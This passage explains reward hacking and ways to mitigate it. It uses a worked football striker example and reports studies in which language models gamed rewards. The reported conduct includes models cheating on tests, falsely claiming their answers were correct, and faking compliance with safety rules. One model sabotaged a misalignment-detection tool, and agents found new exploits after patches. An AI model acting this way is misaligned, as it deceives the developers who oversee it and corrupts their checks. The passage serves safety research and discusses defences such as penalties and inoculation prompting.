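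Anthropic chose the 80 environments because they were faulty, so the experiment shows what training might do without quality control. Comparing the trained model with the earlier copy gives good evidence that the extra training changed it. Comparing it with a copy trained equally long on 80 sound environments would show more directly whether the faults were responsible. When a test had no clear grader, the trained model appeared aligned, which suggests that it had learned to pursue high scores rather than harm for its own sake. Anthropic doesn't regard cheating in training as the only cause of misalignment, or of that summer's incidents.

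An earlier Anthropic study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), found a broader change. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, researchers gave a pretrained model hints about how to manipulate its rewards and then trained it in real programming environments. The model learned to cheat and also began to consider harmful goals, cooperate with imagined bad actors and fake compliance with safety rules. When researchers asked it to help write code for the safety study, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misalignment, although nobody had trained it to deceive.

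Further training on human feedback only partly repaired the model. It behaved well in conversation but stayed misaligned in programming tasks, so a developer who tested it only by chatting would have thought the repair had worked. Because hints helped the model learn to cheat, the study shows what can happen after a model has learned to cheat, but not how readily one would learn to without help.

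### Correcting the measure, the environment or the judge

A designer who finds a fault has several possible repairs.

| Repair | When it suits | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the measure | The designer knows what is missing and can measure it | The new measure has its own gap |
| Close a loophole in the environment | The measure is right, but the agent can score without doing the task | The agent finds another loophole |
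| Add human judgement | People recognise good work when they see it | People check too rarely or judge by appearances |
| Treat the written reward as evidence of intent | The designer can list everything that might matter | The list leaves something out |
| Keep the agent near known behaviour | Ordinary behaviour is already acceptable | The agent can't discover anything much better |

Correcting the measure works for the striker because goals scored are as easy to count as goals conceded. It is harder when the reward omits something difficult to measure, such as honesty. In February 2026, while training Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used a reward intended to encourage honesty, and the model exploited it by adding excessive disclaimers and caveats. The model also wrote notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even when the task mentioned no reviewer.

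Correcting a reward doesn't immediately remove habits that a model learned from the old one. Anthropic therefore discarded three days of training, went back to a copy of the model saved before these habits appeared, and changed the environments before resuming training.

Closing a loophole removes only the exploit that someone has noticed. Suppose the engineer keeps the reward for preventing goals but forbids the striker to kick the ball out of play. The highest proxy return now comes from staying in the penalty area, with a goal difference of −0.3. If the engineer forbids that too, the striker tracks back, with a goal difference of +0.3. Only a third ban, on tracking back, would make normal attacking the best choice, and tracking back is a good way to play. Each ban also requires another training run and someone to spot the new problem.

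Language models find new exploits in much the same way. MIRI describes agents that looked for a test's source code on the code-sharing site GitHub when they couldn't find leaked answers on the web. After Qwen's developers blocked some GitHub actions, their agents tried other commands. OpenAI removed administrator access from agents that had exploited an internal software system, and patched the flaws they had used. Within days the agents had found a new way to communicate through the same system.

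Patches are still worth making, because MIRI reports general agreement that making environments harder to exploit reduces reward hacking. But a developer with many environments may struggle to keep up. By spring 2026 Anthropic was creating environments faster than it could vet them. In April it stopped all changes to them for about a month and rebuilt its review process. It flagged over 10% of the environments in use, for problems ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks, and put them back only once someone had fixed them. Anthropic also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

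Human judgement is useful when no program can score the outcome, but people have to check often enough. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes a game in which models answered questions and reported whether their own answers were correct. When audits were infrequent, the models learned to say their answers were correct whether or not they were.

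A small calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a claim to be correct earns 1 point, but costs 4 points if an audit proves it false, and admitting an error earns 0. If people audit a fraction p of the answers, a false claim earns on average

(1 − p) × 1 − p × 4 = 1 − 5p.

Lying therefore earns more reward on average until people audit more than one answer in five. A larger penalty would reduce the number of audits needed, but it would also punish honest mistakes more heavily. And extra audits don't help if the auditor can be fooled, like the people who judged the robot hand's grasp from a single camera.

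### Treating the reward as evidence of intent

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed a different kind of repair in 2017, called inverse reward design. The agent doesn't take the written reward literally. It treats it as evidence of what the designer wanted, given the situations the designer had in mind. By Bayes' rule,

P(true reward | written reward) ∝ P(written reward | true reward) × P(true reward),

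where ∝ means "is proportional to". The method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the situations they are thinking about. If several true rewards would have made the written one a sensible choice there, the agent stays uncertain between them.

Suppose the engineer was thinking only of strikers that wander, chase the ball or attack normally. The true reward is w × goals scored − goals conceded, and the agent considers w = 0 and w = 1 equally likely. Among those three ways of playing, a reward for preventing goals favours normal attacking, which is best under either value of w. The written reward therefore fits both values equally well, and the agent can't conclude from it that goals scored don't matter.

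When the other three ways of playing become available, the agent can compare them with normal attacking.

| Way of playing | Change in true reward if w = 0 | Change if w = 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks back | +0.3 | −0.1 | +0.10 |
| Camps in own penalty area | +0.6 | −0.7 | −0.05 |
| Kicks the ball out of play | +0.7 | −0.8 | −0.05 |

An agent that bases its choices on the average tracks back to defend rather than kicking the ball out of play. A more cautious agent avoids any change that might make things worse, so it keeps attacking normally and doesn't kick the ball out either.

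This works only because the list of possible rewards includes goals scored. If the engineer forgot to include rewards that depend on fouls, the agent's uncertainty about the reward would not cover fouling. The method also requires information about which situations the designer had in mind. In a large task, the number of possible rewards quickly becomes unmanageable.

### Staying close to ordinary behaviour

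*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) also starts from the behaviour a designer has in mind, which it represents by a reference policy. It limits how far the agent can move from that policy instead of trying to infer the true reward.

"Correlated Proxies: A New Definition and Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking" defines a reward as a correlated proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy has a lower true return than the reference policy. The condition for being a correlated proxy is much less strict than Skalse and colleagues' condition for unhackability, because the proxy may be badly wrong in situations that the reference policy never reaches.

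If the striker's reference policy is an equal mix of the first three rows of the table, its average goal difference is −0.33. Kicking the ball out has a goal difference of −0.40, which is worse, so it counts as reward hacking. Camping in the penalty area doesn't count, because its −0.30 is slightly better than the reference, even though it is 0.7 worse than normal attacking. Some poor play can therefore fail to count as reward hacking when the reference policy also performs poorly.

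Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on how much the true return improves:

(gain in true return) / σ_true ≥ (1/r) × [(gain in proxy return) / σ_proxy − √((1 − r²) × χ²)].

Here σ_true and σ_proxy are the standard deviations of the two rewards under the reference policy. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how far the agent's visit frequencies have moved from the reference. It equals the ratio of each state-action pair's new frequency to its old one, averaged over the new policy's visits, minus 1. If the frequencies haven't changed, χ² is 0.

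The bound makes sense if we think of the proxy as the true reward plus noise. A policy can raise its proxy return by doing the task better or by visiting situations where the noise is high. The square-root term is the most that noise could have contributed. It grows as the policy moves away from the reference and shrinks as the correlation gets stronger.

To work the bound for the striker, treat a whole match as one choice. Under the reference policy, r = 0.997, σ_true = 0.573 and σ_proxy = 0.245. Normal attacking goes from one-third of matches to all of them, so χ² = 1/(1/3) − 1 = 2. The proxy return rises by 0.3, from −1.5 to −1.2, and the guaranteed gain in goal difference is

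(0.573 / 0.997) × [0.3 / 0.245 − √(0.0068 × 2)] ≈ 0.64.

The actual gain is 0.73, from −0.33 to +0.40.

The bound gives no guarantee about kicking the ball out, because the reference policy never does this and the ratio of frequencies would require dividing by zero. Kicking the ball out raises the proxy return by one goal, from −1.5 to −0.5, but lowers the goal difference from −0.33 to −0.40.

Laidlaw and colleagues turn the bound into a training method. The agent maximises

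proxy return − λ√χ², with λ = σ_proxy × √(1 − r²),

so a weaker correlation leads to a stronger penalty. The designer doesn't need the true reward for every episode, but has to estimate r, for example by scoring a sample of ordinary matches on goal difference.

The penalty matters most when the reference strikers use the exploit, but only rarely. Suppose they kick the ball out in 1% of matches and divide the other 99% equally among the first three rows. That 1% lowers the correlation from 0.997 to 0.918, because kicking the ball out has such a high proxy reward. The penalty weight λ is now 0.104.

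| Way of playing | Proxy return | √χ² | Proxy return after penalty | Lower bound on change in goal difference | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always attacks normally | −1.20 | 1.42 | −1.35 | +0.33 | +0.73 |
| Always kicks the ball out | −0.50 | 9.95 | −1.54 | −0.11 | −0.07 |
| Attacks in 85% of matches, kicks the ball out in 15% | −1.10 | 1.85 | −1.29 | +0.48 | +0.61 |

The last row has the highest penalised return of any mixture, so the penalty keeps the striker from using the exploit in most matches but doesn't eliminate it. The team's goal difference is +0.28, compared with −0.40 without the penalty.

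### Why chi-squared, and why visits

Chatbot developers already use a similar limit. When they train a model on human preferences, they usually penalise the KL divergence between its answers and the original model's. Laidlaw and colleagues recommend two changes to this penalty.

The first is to replace KL divergence with chi-squared divergence, which more heavily penalises behaviour that is rare under the reference policy. If an agent always does something that the reference policy does one time in 100, the KL divergence is 4.6 and √χ² is about 10. If the reference policy does it one time in 10,000, the KL divergence only doubles, to 9.2, but √χ² rises to about 100. Because KL divergence grows so slowly, the proxy reward from a rare exploit can easily outweigh the penalty.

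They also recommend measuring how often the agent visits each situation, as well as how it acts there. Suppose an ordinary striker makes 1,000 decisions, each equally likely to be a 30-centimetre step forward or back, while another steps back 55% of the time. Their choices differ very little at each decision (a KL divergence of 0.005), but by the end the second striker is on average 30 metres further back, and spends much of the match in parts of the pitch that the first rarely visits. (These numbers are also invented, and ignore the edges of the pitch.) Laidlaw and colleagues found the same effect with insulin, where a policy that gave slightly less at each dose led to typical glucose levels far outside the healthy range.

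Visit frequencies are harder to measure than actions. The researchers trained a second network to distinguish the agent's visits from the reference policy's. They used its output to estimate the ratio of the agent's visit frequency to the reference policy's, and lowered the agent's reward where that ratio was high.

They tested the penalties on the traffic, pandemic and insulin tasks from Pan and colleagues, on a chatbot, and on a small grid world. In the grid world, a robot has to water tomatoes but also gets proxy reward for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appear to be watered. For the chatbot, a large reward model stood in for the true reward. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, where higher is better. The traffic and insulin figures are in thousands.

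| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Insulin | Chatbot | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy without a penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared penalty on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL penalty on visits | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
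| Chi-squared penalty on visits | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, the agents did much worse than the reference policy on every task. Penalties on visits clearly helped in the pandemic and insulin tasks, where penalties on actions hardly helped. The chatbot gives a single answer to each prompt, which makes the two kinds of penalty equivalent, so it has no separate results for visits. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the penalties to differ for language models that hold long conversations or use tools.

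Switching from KL to chi-squared helps less than switching from penalising actions to penalising visits. In a variant that counted only the states an agent visited, KL did slightly better than chi-squared on the pandemic task, scoring −10.24 against −10.68. The table shows each method at its best penalty weight, which the researchers found by measuring the true reward. A designer who can't measure the true reward would have to choose the weight some other way and would probably get worse results. However, penalising visits worked well over a wider range of weights than penalising actions did.

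### Training against the worst reward that fits

Many true rewards can have the same correlation with a proxy. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train an agent to do as well as possible under the least favourable of them. They consider every true reward that has correlation r with the proxy under the reference policy, along with a given average and standard deviation. If z is the gain in proxy return, measured in standard deviations, they prove that

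gain in true return ≥ σ_true × [r × z − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − z²)].

With the original reference policy, which never kicks the ball out, always attacking normally gives z = 0.3 / 0.245 ≈ 1.22. The guaranteed gain is 0.67 goals, slightly more than the earlier 0.64. Subtracting z² improves the guarantee because a change in behaviour that raises the proxy is partly the kind of change the designer wants.

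In this small example, only two true rewards fit the assumptions.

| Way of playing | Goal difference | Worst reward that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Wanders | −1.00 | −1.07 |
| Chases the ball | −0.40 | −0.27 |
| Attacks normally | +0.40 | +0.33 |

Under the second reward, normal attacking beats the average by exactly 0.67, so no better guarantee is possible without more information.

A designer often has more information. A second version of the method treats the true reward as a weighted sum of known features, so the designer can read the worst case as a set of weights. If the striker's features are goals scored and goals conceded, the worst reward subtracts 3.67 points for each goal conceded and 1 point for each goal scored. A designer who knows that teams like to score can rule this out, which leaves only goal difference. Real tasks have many more features and a less certain correlation,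 so more candidate rewards would usually remain.

In five test environments, both versions had better worst-case returns than the method of Laidlaw and colleagues. This is partly expected, since they were trained for the worst case. Their higher and steadier average returns over a wide range of correlations are stronger evidence. But the correlation doesn't restrict the reward in situations that the reference policy never visits. The worst-case reward there can be arbitrarily bad, so this method also has to keep the agent out of those situations.

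### What the limits cost

All these limits also block good behaviour that nobody has tried. Tracking back improves on the striker's reference policy by 0.63 goals per match, but that policy never tracks back, so the bound gives tracking back no more support than kicking the ball out.

The limit hurts performance more if the engineer has seen only beginners. Suppose the reference policy is an equal mix of wandering and chasing the ball. The correlation between the two rewards is exactly 1, because two points always lie on a straight line. Even so, the bound doesn't cover normal attacking. The best policy within the limit is to chase the ball, with a goal difference of −0.4, so the limit would prevent the striker from learning to play well.

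In experiments by Laidlaw and colleagues, training with the chi-squared penalty on visits achieved about 85% of the improvement from training on the true reward in the traffic and insulin tasks, but only 11% in the pandemic task. Stopping training early, as Karwowski and colleagues propose, also gives up possible improvements.

An engineer could widen the limit gradually by adding matches in which the striker tracks back to the reference, once a coach has watched and approved them. The safeguard then depends partly on the coach's judgement, including any mistakes the coach makes.

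### Changing what a model is told during training

With language models, developers can also change the instructions that accompany a faulty reward. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) introduced a technique in which developers explicitly request the unwanted behaviour during training. For example, to keep a model from learning to cheat on programming tests, they add an instruction to hard-code a solution that passes the tests. They remove the instruction after training, hoping the model has learned to cheat only when asked.

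Anthropic's November 2025 study tried this in reinforcement learning. The Decoder reports that instructions allowing reward hacking greatly reduced the other misbehaviour, while strict warnings against hacking led to far more misbehaviour. The proposed explanation is that a model that cheats against instructions comes to associate cheating with wrongdoing in general, which makes it more likely to deceive and sabotage. Permission to cheat would keep it from forming that association.

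Researchers have since compared a range of wordings. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) lists five: "Please reward hack whenever you get the opportunity", a statement that the only goal is to pass the grading script, a neutral version, a plain request not to hack, and a warning that only dangerously misaligned AIs would use such hacks.

Inoculation prompting gives the model permission to cheat but doesn't repair the reward, so training still reinforces cheating. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) tested this on a coding task where the grader accepted any test function the model wrote, as long as it ran without an error. After ordinary training, the model hacked 49.8% of the time when evaluated with the same system prompt as in training. With inoculation prompting, the rate was between 23% and 45%, depending on the system prompt, with wide margins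 of error. The paper calls this suppression partial and inconsistent.

The protection can also depend on wording. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) cites a finding by Riché and colleagues that statements similar in form to the training instruction can trigger misbehaviour even when they mean the opposite. A user who asks a model not to cheat might therefore bring the cheating back. Another approach puts the message into documents the model trains on, but *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found that fine-tuning on synthetic documents did not protect against the spread of misbehaviour.

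*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes labelling the feedback instead. The training prompt indicates whether a weak or a strong evaluation will follow, so the model can learn how its behaviour should change as the evaluation gets better. If that works, developers could ask for behaviour suited to a stronger evaluation than any used in training. So far the evidence is two deliberately small experiments.

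Anthropic uses inoculation prompting as a backstop for hacks that its other checks miss. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* notes, citing the company's risk reports, that Anthropic used the technique on Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. According to MIRI, nobody has a good understanding of why it works. The November 2025 study recommends it only as one of several defences.

Another defence is to train on environments designed to teach good behaviour. In its August 2026 post, Anthropic reported evidence that such environments can substantially reduce reward hacking. In a later assessment of that summer's incidents, Anthropic found that biased reasoning had decreased across its production models over time, and tentatively credited better training environments. But its tests before release had not indicated misalignment as severe as the incidents revealed.

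### A repaired reward for the striker

The engineer now has enough to write a better reward and training plan:

1. The striker gets +1 when its team scores and −1 when its team concedes.
2. Every match runs to full time, with throw-ins when the ball leaves the pitch, and the teams change ends at half-time.
3. At first, a penalty keeps the striker close to a reference policy that includes normal attacking and tracking back. The engineer relaxes it as new ways of playing pass inspection.
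4. The engineer keeps matches against unfamiliar teams out of training and uses them to check the result.

Normal attacking is the best policy in the striker table under this reward, and the reference policy already includes it. But goal difference still isn't quite what the team wants. If goals are scored at random at the table's average rates, the match results are as follows.

| Way of playing | Wins | Draws | Losses |
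|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks normally | 46.7% | 24.7% | 28.6% |
| Tracks back | 42.9% | 29.5% | 27.6% |
| Kicks the ball out of play | 5.9% | 57.7% | 36.4% |

A striker that plays a normal attacking game wins more matches than one that tracks back, but it also loses slightly more often. If the team needs only a draw to reach the next round, it should prefer the striker that tracks back. The repaired reward doesn't reflect this, because it is the same whatever result the team needs. The engineer could instead reward the striker when the team gets the result it needs, but the striker would then get only one reward per match and learn more slowly.

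The reward also leaves out everything that doesn't change the score. If the simulator has no referee, the striker could improve its goal difference by fouling every defender who comes near, and the engineer would find out only by watching the matches.
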